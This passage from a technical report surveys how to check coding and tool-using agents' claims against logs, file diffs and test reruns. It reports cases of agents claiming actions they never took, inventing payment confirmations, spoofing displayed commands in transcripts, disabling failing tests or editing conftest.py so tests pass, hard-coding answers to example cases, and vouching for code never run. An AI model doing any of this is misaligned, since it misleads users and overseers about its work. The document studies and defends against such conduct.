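A migration may have run without a matching entry in the agent's log, for two ordinary reasons. The agent may have put the command in a script, so that the log shows only the script's name, or it may have given the migration to a subagent, whose calls are in a separate log. A checker who finds no matching entry should look in the script and the subagent's log before concluding that the claim is false. A log that shows only a script's name also cannot support a claim that the agent did nothing else, because the script may have run other commands.

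### Actions that agents did not take

In a study published in April 2025, Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often told users it had run a Python program, sometimes on a laptop outside the chat, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model tended to invent more details to defend them. Checking these claims didn't require a log, since knowing which tools the model had was enough to show they were false.

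Agents with working tools also claim actions they did not take. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, in which three models were tested on twelve routine tasks such as handling refunds and booking flights. In some runs, the agent said a task was complete although it had never made the necessary calls. In one refund case, the agent revealed a customer's internal risk rating to that customer and then reported that it had not. The stored message was enough to show that this report was false.

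In another run, the agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. The agent promised an attachment in the email, but its tool call included none. Two steps earlier, it had noted that it could not read the handbook file and would be unable to attach it. A check that looked only for a call to the email tool would have passed this run. The language model used to judge the runs caught the error by comparing the email's text with the arguments of the call.

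While booking a flight, an agent made real clicks but reported a payment confirmation that no tool result contained. It clicked a Pay button, and the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent took no snapshot, but wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. A later snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, claimed to see the reservation details, entered two flights in a calendar as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete.

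Baek and colleagues do not count these mismatches or name the three models, so their examples don't show how common the problem is. Few of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected from coding sessions were outright inventions, so invention may be a small part of the problem in coding.

### Who writes the log

Developers who train or test an agent usually run its commands in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, and keep the harness and its log outside it. If the agent can't escape the sandbox, it can add to the log only by making calls, so the log is an independent record of its actions. In a deployed product, the company that operates the agent usually controls the harness and could change the log. If the agent works directly on a user's computer, it may also be able to change the log. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts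 after a security incident and found that agents had spoofed small parts of roughly 7% of them. The agents had worked out how to run a different command from the one displayed.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build or run agents, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that the software could add to but not change, but the same software wrote the entries. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen. The study's human annotators did not check this result.

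Even a harness that is not designed to mislead can omit events from its log. SWE-agent, a research harness for coding, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the saved records looked complete. The rejected calls never ran, so their absence does not affect a claim such as "I ran the migration". But an agent could truthfully report that it had tried something, and the log would not show the attempt.

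A checker can compare records kept by separate systems. Zhao constructs an example in which an agent's log contains an email's recipient, a fingerprint of its attachment and the permission the agent used. The log of a separate authorization server shows that a person approved this permission for the same recipient and attachment. Four seconds after the approval, the mail gateway logs the delivery, with a matching fingerprint that it computed itself. An invented entry in the agent's log would have to match both other records. The comparison also requires a way to link the entries, such as a shared identifier. For another email in the example, the agent's log lacks both the identifier and the permission, and the authorization server's log for that hour is lost, so nobody can tell whether the email followed the policy.

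### Hash chains and signatures

The fingerprints in a hash chain are hashes, which a hash function computes from text of any length. Even a small change to the text gives a different hash. If someone later edits entry 21, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 22. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so someone else needs to keep a copy of the latest hash for comparison. A signature also shows that whoever produced the entry had a particular secret key.

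These methods protect an entry only after it has been written. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this limit with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's record of its own runs and made aider write false entries during the runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In 14 others, it added a sentence the model had never produced. One of these added sentences, at the end of the record, reported that the tests passed.

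The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because Aider had computed the hashes from the false record. A log outside the harness exposed all 28 faults because it contained what the model had actually sent. Dai and colleagues created the faults themselves, so the test shows that a hash chain can miss false records, but not how often harnesses write them.

### A second log outside the harness

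A separate process can keep the outside log because any harness has to contact the model and act on the environment. The process stores every request to the model and every reply, and logs each program that starts and each file that changes. A script can then compare this log with the harness's own record. The harness omitted anything that appears only in the outside log, and invented or altered anything that appears only in its own record.

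To test this on unfamiliar records, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before making 84 runs with GPT-5.5 on fourteen coding tasks in three harnesses. They then made 66 altered copies of the records, each with one item removed, changed or added, and the comparison detected 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 original records, although in 15 of them it correctly found calls that SWE-agent had dropped. In an earlier test on five record formats, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. That number fell to one after Dai and colleagues extended the list of permitted differences, but they did so partly after reading those records, so the 84-run test is better evidence about false alarms.

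A harness can also give the model false information. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failing test's output into a passing one before it reached the model or the harness's record. If the agent then reported that the tests passed, its prompt, the tool-call log and the stored model traffic would all support the claim, because all three contained the false output. However, the process log recorded the test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

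Reading the harness's record more carefully is a poor substitute for having a second log. Dai and colleagues asked three language models whether records had been altered in ways designed to be inconspicuous. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but also suspected 42% of the originals, which would make its warnings hard to use. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

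The outside log can be trusted only if its operator is honest, since the operator could rewrite it. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues could check the log against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched exactly. The log also lacks the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. It has only the exit code of the program that produced the output. The missing output could come from an agent's final test run. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each, and longer runs may cause new difficulties.

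### Signed receipts

A log can also be used to check a report before the user reads it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a program that compares an agent's answer with signed receipts for its tool calls. The harness executes each call and produces one receipt, which contains the tool's name, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the senders of emails. It signs the receipt with a secret key the model cannot access. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, it labels each factual claim with a class and the receipt the claim relies on.

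Basu adapts the classes from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. A claim may repeat a tool's output, infer something from it, make a comparison, cite an outside source, report that nothing was found, or have no evidence behind it. The program checks each class differently. For "Alice sent you three emails", it checks that the number matches the count in a receipt, but for "Alice seems worried", it checks only that there were emails from Alice. "No emails were found" requires a receipt with zero results. The program flags claims without evidence as unverifiable.

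Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed cases in four languages. The agent's answer was correct in 600 of them, and the other 1,200 each contained one of six kinds of inserted error, with 200 cases per kind.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found, although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
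| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The program also flagged 4% of the correct answers, and it added about 12 milliseconds per answer. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six rates average 87%. The test is also probably easier than real use. Basu created each invented tool call by inserting a reference to an identifier that did not exist, which a program can look up. A real agent may just write "I ran the tests", and then the checker has to work out which call, if any, the sentence refers to. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones.

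The model has to add the labels itself. Between 85% and 92% of answers included them, depending on the model, and the program treated the rest as having no evidence. A model could also label a guess as a tool's output. Without the labels, NabaOS can still catch invented calls and wrong counts, but it is less reliable at detecting inferences presented as facts.

In the receipt format that Basu prints, the signature covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the result count or the extracted facts. Basu nevertheless writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A checker could still verify the count by keeping the full output, confirming its hash and counting the results again. The signing method, HMAC, uses the same key to create and verify a signature, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Receipts can therefore protect an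 operator against a model's fabricated claims, but they prove little to an outsider who distrusts the operator. A receipt is also valid when the tool returned wrong data.

### Linking a report to its evidence

One sentence in a report on a long session may depend on dozens of log entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that helps reviewers find them. It runs alongside Codex, copies the session transcript unchanged and splits it into records of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups related records and adds labelled links between them. A link may show that a command produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final message and follow the links back to the original entries.

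In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent added a safeguard for missing points, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned a single passing run. From the links, the reviewer could see that the first run had covered the path-finding and a later test had covered the safeguard, and therefore how much of the message the evidence supported.

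Kim and colleagues do not measure how often the links are right or whether they help reviewers find more errors. Fixed rules produce the basic records, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation and may be incomplete or wrong. A link labelled "supports" is another claim to check, so the program keeps the original entries available next to the graph.

### Calls that succeed without the intended effect

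If the log in the invoice example is complete and tamper-proof, and entry 24 is genuine, the log supports claim 1, but it does not show that the missing invoices are back. A migration might include a command to correct every invoice with a certain date format. If no invoice has that format, the command changes nothing but still finishes without an error, because updating zero rows is valid.

Claim 5, that finance has been emailed, has a similar gap. An email tool may return success as soon as a mail server accepts the message, before anyone knows whether the address exists. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, from AI Digest, describes a public experiment in which several Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Their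 action logs could support the claim that they sent the emails, but checking whether anyone received them would require evidence from the mail system.

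## File diffs and claims about edits

An edit leaves evidence in the edited file, so a checker can often settle a claim about it without the tool-call log. The usual evidence is a diff, which compares two versions of a set of files line by line and shows the lines removed and added. A diff of `dates.py` from before and after the run can settle claim 2 in the invoice report, "I changed `parse_date` in `dates.py`", but it is much weaker evidence of what the change does.

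### Taking a diff that can be trusted

Most software projects keep their files in Git, which stores successive versions as commits. The plain `git diff` command omits changes that the agent has already committed or staged for a commit, so the diff can be empty even when the agent has edited files. To catch these changes, the checker records the identifier of the latest commit before the run and later compares the final files with that commit. The identifier is a hash of the commit's contents and history, so the agent can't substitute a different starting point under the same identifier.

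Even with a fixed starting point, some changes are easy to miss or misread.

| Kind of file | What the diff shows | What the checker also needs |
|---|---|---|
| New file that Git does not track yet | Nothing | A list of untracked files |
| File that Git has instructions to ignore, such as local settings | Nothing | A copy of the file from before the run |
| Renamed file | A rename if the contents are similar enough, otherwise a deletion and a new file | A direct comparison of the old and new files |
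| File that a program generates from other files | Often thousands of changed lines | A fresh copy generated from the same sources |
| Submodule, a repository nested inside another | Only the identifier of the nested repository's commit | A diff inside the submodule |

GitHub may also cut off the diff of a very large change (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*). A diff taken from a local copy of the repository avoids this problem. However, a diff between the start and end of a run doesn't show edits that the agent made and then undid, or who made each edit. Who made an edit matters if a developer was working in the same folder.

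The checker also has to choose the right end point for the diff. In case r4055 from Yang and colleagues, the agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, but the request had merged before the fix existed. The agent had pushed the fix to the request's branch, so a diff of the branch would have appeared to support the claim, while a diff of the merged version would have contradicted it. A release of the merged version would have lacked the fix.

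### From a changed file to changed behaviour

Suppose the diff of the invoice repair contains these lines, where a plus sign marks an addition:

```
--- a/dates.py
+++ b/dates.py
@@ -12,4 +12,6 @@
 def parse_date(text):
     """Turn a written date into a date object."""
     text = text.strip()
+    if "-" in text:
+        return datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d")
     return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
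```

Before the edit, the function accepted only dates such as 03/04/2026. Now it also accepts 2026-04-03.

A program can check that `dates.py` changed by comparing the two versions, but to check that `parse_date` changed, it must also determine where the function begins and ends. Here the diff includes the function's first line, but a diff of a long function may show only a few lines from the middle. Testora, a testing tool that Pradel (2025) presents in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, solves this by parsing the new file into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and finding the innermost function that encloses each change. It also compares the old and new trees to filter out edits that affect only comments. A new comment inside `parse_date` would make claim 2 literally true, but few readers would count it as changing the function.

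Claim 2 is therefore supported if the diff comes from the delivered version and nobody else edited the file. The claim doesn't cover what the new lines do, which is probably what the company cares about.

Reading the code can settle some claims about behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' infinite-scroll example (report n444), the code fetched items a page at a time, but a "Load more" button triggered the next fetch. The checker had to read the code for the trigger as well as the code for the fetch.

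In another of their cases, r5362, the claimed code was present but did not always take effect. The agent had to exclude sessions that already belonged to a project's main branch from a list of sessions to restore. It reported that a function filtered them out before displaying the results. It had added the filtering loop, and the recorded tests passed. But under one condition, an earlier `return` skipped the step that identified the main-branch sessions, so the filter had nothing to exclude. The diff supported the claim that the function contained a filter, but a checker had to follow the order of execution to learn when it worked.

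An edit can also affect code that the diff does not show. Suppose another part of the bookkeeping program relies on `parse_date` to raise an error for dates with hyphens, and sets those invoices aside for a person to check. After the edit, that code will no longer set them aside, even though none of its own lines have changed.

### How often descriptions disagree with diffs

When an agent opens a pull request, it usually writes a description of the changes for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentioned appeared in the diff, and whether its wording suited the type of task. To choose a cutoff score, two of them read 600 pull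 requests and labelled the descriptions as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. In the full dataset, 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored below the cutoff.

This is a rough estimate of clear mismatches. In the annotated sample, 74% of the descriptions that the score flagged were misaligned, and it flagged only 55% of all the misaligned descriptions. The score counts partially aligned descriptions as acceptable and cannot detect a false statement about what a function does. It is therefore a much narrower measure than Yang and colleagues' count of unfaithful reports.

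Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partially or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming a change that the agent had not implemented. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or unfinished text. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 flagged descriptions, and unimplemented changes made up 74.0% of its problems. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of these descriptions may have been plans for work that the agent never finished.

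Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The flagged ones that merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 hours for the rest. Copilot accounts for much of the difference in acceptance, because maintainers accepted only 3.4% of its flagged pull requests. Excluding Copilot, the published figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the others. Flagged pull requests were still associated with lower acceptance and longer merge times after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This doesn't show that the descriptions influenced reviewers, since unfinished work could explain both a false description and a rejection.

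Ogenrwot and Businge studied the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, and reached the more reassuring conclusion that agents' descriptions are generally coherent with their edits. They used language models to turn each description and diff into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how similar the two were. With one model, CodeBERT, the average similarity was 0.94 for 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 0.93 for 5,081 by people.

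Both findings can be true because similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing. A description that correctly names a new upload feature but invents a test for it would probably still score highly. Even the lowest CodeBERT score among the agents' pull requests was 0.72, which leaves little room to separate bad descriptions from good ones. An average over thousands of pull requests also hides rare failures. The samples differed too. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, whereas more than two-thirds of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged were never merged.

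Gong and colleagues tested whether an embedding model could detect misaligned descriptions, and only 8% of those it flagged were misaligned. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which also relies on similarity scores, acknowledges that they may not fully capture factual correctness. A checker has to look for each claimed change separately in the diff.

### Language models as checkers

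Language models can compare individual claims with a diff, but they find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on commit messages, the short descriptions that accompany saved changes. They took real commits from Apache projects and used Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce one of seven kinds of error into the messages. After filtering, the dataset had 32,160 consistent and 19,967 inconsistent messages. A manual check of 700 altered messages found that 694 were inconsistent with the code.

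The table gives the percentage of inconsistent messages that the models detected with a plain prompt. The averages come from the published results for each model.

| Error in the message | Average of six models | Kimi-K2-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file name or path | 73% | 91% |
| Wrong component | 69% | 92% |
| Extra change that did not happen | 66% | 94% |
| Wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 66% | 82% |
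| Significant change left out | 64% | 85% |
| Wrong function name | 61% | 82% |
| Wrong purpose | 47% | 67% |

The models appear to have missed about 36% of the inconsistent messages and wrongly rejected about 14% of the consistent ones. The paper's summary seems to have swapped the two labels, since it reports that the models correctly classified 85.95% of inconsistent messages and 63.8% of consistent ones. The paper's results by error type, weighted by the number of messages of each type, instead give a detection rate of about 64% for inconsistent messages. All six models are open-weight and date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

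On average, the models missed more than a quarter of the wrong file names, although a simple program could look up each name in the diff. It makes sense to run such a program first and use the model only for claims that require interpretation.

A false claim about an edit's purpose is the hardest to detect because the diff may not contain the evidence. For example, developers of the database Apache Doris removed a line of debugging code to fix a bug. An altered commit message correctly described the removal but gave its purpose as improving monitoring. The removed line was compatible with either purpose, and the model gpt-oss-20b accepted the message under all four prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried.

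### "Behaviour is unchanged"

Agents often claim that an edit, such as a refactoring (reorganizing code), leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. No algorithm can decide every such claim. If a checker could always determine whether two programs behave the same, it could also determine whether any given program P eventually finishes. It would compare a program that runs P, discards its output and then prints "done" with a program that prints "done" immediately. The two behave the same exactly when P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program finishes.

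Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025) derives the undecidability of program equivalence from it. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) notes that equivalence can be settled for much real code. The edit to `parse_date` is an easy case. Every date that the old version accepted has slashes and no hyphens, so it skips the new lines, reaches the same final line as before and produces the same result.

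When a proof is too difficult, a checker can use differential testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the results. A single difference contradicts the claim that the code's behavior didn't change. Matching results show only that the versions agree on those inputs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out this limit for tests in general.

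Differential testing can also support a claim that behavior changed. Given 2026-04-03, the old `parse_date` raises an error and the new one returns a date. A test with 03/04/2026 passes on both versions. *ADAPT* (2026), a system that generates tests for pull requests, treats such tests as uninformative about the change.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up small benchmark programs, and to return the original if they could not do so safely. They then compared each refactored program with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the 3,538 usable results behaved differently from the original. The benchmarks' own tests missed about 21% of these. Most of the models are now old, and the programs are much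 smaller than typical software projects.

Testora applies differential testing to pull requests. It uses a language model to write tests for the changed functions, runs them on the code before and after the change, and uses the model to check whether any difference in behavior matches the stated intention. In one pull request to SciPy, a scientific computing library, the developers meant only to support more array types. Testora detected that the result of an entropy calculation had changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285 for the same numbers, which the developers confirmed was a bug. In total, Pradel found 19 pull requests that introduced bugs. Judging intention was the weaker step, as only 58% of the differences that the model classified as unintended really were.

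A difference does not by itself show that the new version is wrong. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) compared agents' repairs that had passed a benchmark's tests with the developers' own repairs. They found that 29.6% of the agents' repairs behaved differently from the developers'. They inspected 77 of the differing repairs and judged 28.6% of those to be certainly incorrect.

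Finding no difference is weak evidence if the tests never reach the edited code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) improved on Testora by telling the model how to reach the changed functions and which changed lines its tests had missed. Using the same model, DiffTestGen found differences in 350 of 439 pull requests, while Testora found them in 251. One of the additional cases was a single-line edit to Keras, a machine-learning library, where every test Testora generated had failed before reaching the edited line.

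Hu and colleagues count two versions as different only if their outputs differ, only one raises an error, or they raise different types of error. An edit that makes a function slower, or makes it write to another database table without changing its output, would therefore pass the comparison.

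## Test reruns and claims that the code works

When a coding agent reports that its code works, its evidence is usually a test run. The company could take claim 3 in the invoice report, "All 212 tests pass", to mean that the agent ran the tests, that they passed, that they pass on the version it delivered, or that the program now works. The first two can be true when the others are false, and checking each of the four requires a different record.

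| Claim | Record that can settle it |
|---|---|
| I ran the tests | Log entry for the test command |
| They passed | Exit code and full output of that run |
| They pass on the delivered version | Result of a run on exactly the delivered files |
| The code works | No single record, though tests under realistic conditions can support narrower claims, such as "it reads dates with hyphens" |

### Reading the result of a run

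A test run normally leaves an exit code and a summary with counts of passed, failed and skipped tests. Pytest, a widely used test runner for Python, returns exit code 0 if no test failed and 1 if any did. It still returns 0 if it skipped 60 of 212 tests and the rest passed, so the exit code alone cannot verify a claim that all the tests passed.

The way an agent calls the test runner can also hide a failure. To save space in the prompt, agents often send long test output through a second program that keeps only a few lines. By default, the exit code in the log is then that of the second program, which can succeed even when the tests fail.

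Filtering also caused the false "All clean" in case r6827, the code-checker case from Yang and colleagues. The agent kept only the output lines containing "Checked" and apparently took "No fixes applied" to mean that nothing needed fixing. But the checker, Biome, can print the same summary when it has found errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents quote such a line next to the claim it is meant to support. That would help users who know Biome, but others might misread the line as the agent did.

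### The tested version and the delivered version

Suppose the log of the invoice repair continues with these entries:

| Entry | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved |
| 32 | `python -m pytest` | Exit code 0, 212 passed |
| 33 | Edit `dates.py` | Saved |
| 34 | `git commit` | Commit `9e41c07` |

Entry 32 supports "I ran the tests" and "they passed". But claim 3 is in the present tense, and the company will use commit `9e41c07`, which includes the later edit in entry 33. The log therefore doesn't show whether claim 3 is true. If the edit changed only a comment, a checker could use a diff to show that the earlier result still applies. If it changed how the function recognizes a hyphen, someone has to run the tests again. A failure would contradict claim 3, but it would still be true that the agent had seen 212 tests pass.

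A harness could store a hash of the project's files with each test run. A reviewer could then easily detect a result from another version of the code, because its hash would differ from that of the delivered files.

*AgentSWE* does something similar for the agents that its builders deliver. When development ends, the benchmark freezes the delivery and its software environment, and later confirms that neither has changed. Reviewers could therefore compare the frozen files with the versions the builder had run. In the tasks that required a complete new agent, 42 runs ended with a final report, and the records contradicted six of these reports. In four, including the GPT-5.6 Sol report on its two development cases, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The other two contradicted feedback that the builder had already received. One round after both development cases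 had scored 5 out of 100, one builder, Qwen3.6, called its agent complete and validated.

In another *AgentSWE* run, the builder, GPT-5.5, reported on the wrong version. It had submitted several versions of an agent that operates a desktop computer, and the benchmark froze the third because it scored highest in development. The final report describes safer file writing and more tolerant input handling in `run_harness.py`. Those features were in the fourth version, and the frozen version's `run_harness.py` was byte-for-byte identical to the one the builder had started with.

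A health check can also pass while an old version of the software is running. In case r4587 from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but its result included the ID of an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

### Rerunning the tests

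A rerun replaces the question of what the agent tested with a new test of what it delivered. For the invoice repair, the checker could use these commands, where `4b7d2aa` is the last commit before the agent began:

```
git clone /srv/git/books.git check && cd check
git checkout 9e41c07
python -m pytest -rs; echo $?
rm -r tests && git checkout 4b7d2aa -- tests
python -m pytest -rs; echo $?
```

The first two lines make a fresh copy of the repository and select the delivered commit. The copy leaves out any file the agent created but never committed, so a test that needs such a file will fail for the checker as it would for the company. The third line runs the whole suite, lists the skipped tests and prints the exit code. The test command should come from the project's instructions, because an extra option can exclude tests. A result of 212 passed, none failed and none skipped supports claim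 3.

The checker also has to pin the environment by installing fixed versions of Python and every library on the project's list. An agent may have installed a library on its own machine without adding it to that list. The tests would then pass for the agent but fail for anyone who installed only the listed libraries.

The last two lines restore the original tests and run them on the delivered code, in case the agent changed the tests to make them pass. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) reports such changes in an experiment that gave eight models solvable repair tasks and then introduced obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent could not edit. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash disabled the failing test. Another way around the obstacle was to edit `conftest.py`, a file that pytest loads before the tests, so that the tests ran a substitute for the locked code and could pass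 without a fix to the faulty code. A checker should therefore restore the test configuration too, including any files outside the `tests` folder.

These changes seem to be rare. Of the runs where only outside help could remove the obstacle, 3.8% contained a request that Chen and colleagues classed as unsafe, and more than half of that 3.8% involved guessing passwords. The agents in that experiment also had more reason than usual to tamper with tests, because they could not fix the code legitimately.

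A restored test can fail without showing that the repair is wrong. Suppose an old test expects the bookkeeping program to set aside invoices with hyphenated dates for a person to check. The repair makes the program accept those dates, and the agent updated the test to match, so the old version now fails. Someone at the company has to decide which behaviour is right. Some tests also give different results on identical code, for instance because they depend on timing, so a failed test may need to be rerun several times.

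Even a careful rerun cannot show what the agent knew when it wrote its report. Chen and colleagues make this point about their own tests of the finished repairs. If the agent never tested commit `9e41c07` and the rerun passes, claim 3 is true, but the agent lacked sufficient evidence for it.

### How agents mark unverified work

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents finished a task by calling a tool with three fields: a summary, a flag for whether tests had passed, and a reason if verification was incomplete. An agent could thus admit that it had not verified a repair without declaring the task a failure. When Chen and colleagues audited the positive flags, they counted a flag as supported only if the agent had successfully run relevant code or tests on the delivered version in the real project.

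Three of the obstacles left the agent able to edit the code but interfered with testing. Agents finished with the flag set to "not verified" in 78.8% of runs when the sandbox stopped responding after the edit, in 37.3% when the Python environment was damaged, and in only 12.1% when the test files were unreadable.

The last figure does not imply a false-claim rate of 87.9%, because some of the remaining runs may have reached the limit of 80 steps without a final report. An agent that cannot open the project's tests can also write its own script to run the repaired code, which may justify a positive flag under the audit's rule. But a user who sees the flag will probably assume that the project's tests passed. The flag would be easier to interpret if the agent also had to give the command it ran and the commit it tested.

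When the agents could hand a blocked task to a person, their notes often left out information about their own work. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of these notes and found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Progress included finished edits, remaining work and verification status, so the share that omitted verification alone is unknown. The model had only the task and the note, so it could assess whether the notes were complete but not whether they were accurate.

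### Tests that accept wrong code

Even a genuine pass on the delivered version covers only what the tests exercise. In case r5260 from Yang and colleagues, the plugin passed its startup test with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the coding program OpenCode, but hung when the user tried it with the real program. Their faithful version of the agent's report gives the test result, mentions the mock client and adds that startup in OpenCode still needs to be checked.

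Tests are even weaker evidence if the agent can fit its code to them. One *AgentSWE* builder had to create an agent that answers questions about databases, and could try it on two example cases. It delivered a program that looked for phrases from those two cases and ran queries written specifically for them. The program averaged 96 out of 100 on the examples but crashed on all six withheld cases, five times within a hundredth of a second. This case was extreme, but large drops in score were common. Of the 50 runs that had to produce a new agent, eleven ended development with a score of at least 90, but their agents averaged 9.9 on the withheld cases.

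Benchmarks for coding agents try to prevent this by hiding the tests. SWE-bench, the best known, takes its tasks from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of hidden tests, and a repair has to pass both:

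- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. For the invoice repair, a test that reads 2026-04-03 would be one.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and show whether the repair broke something else. A test that reads 03/04/2026 would be one.

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that the benchmark's creators ran the tests on both versions to confirm this pattern. A fail-to-pass test is much better evidence than a test that would have passed without the edits. However, showing which of several edits made it pass requires a controlled comparison.

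Some incorrect repairs still pass the tests. Wang and colleagues' comparison of agents' and developers' repairs implies that about 8% of passing repairs were certainly incorrect, if the ones they inspected were typical. Wang and colleagues also found that SWE-bench left out test files that the developers had not modified for their fix, so a repair could break behaviour covered by those files and still pass. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that 7.8% of passing repairs, on average across three systems, passed only because of this flaw. It also cites an earlier manual review of 251 repairs made by an agent using GPT-4, of which 12.75% were incorrect but passed.

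*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why tests accept wrong code. Some tests never run the code that the repair affects, and others run it but check the result too superficially. *SWE-ABS* addresses the first problem by tracing which code the repair affects and generating tests that reach it. It addresses the second by writing plausible but wrong repairs that pass the existing tests, then generating new tests to reject them. A project could use the second method on an agent's work by asking what mistake the current tests would miss.

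### Tests that reject correct code

A failed test can also be misleading. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had already screened for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

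In 35.5% of the audited tasks, a solution could pass the tests only if it used a particular implementation. For example, one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, is to make a diagram tool take account of type annotations. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A working fix that uses another name fails before any test can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One such task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems with one function in the mathematics library SymPy. The benchmark's description includes only one of the three, but its tests cover them all.

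An agent that solved the SymPy task as described could truthfully report that it had fixed the problem, but the benchmark would still record a failure. A grader that treated the test result as the truth would then penalize an accurate report.

OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, so the audit was likely to find tests that reject correct code but provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong code. It also found a reason to be cautious about passes, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model apparently passed by using memorized knowledge of Django's later history, which would not help it with a company's private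 code.

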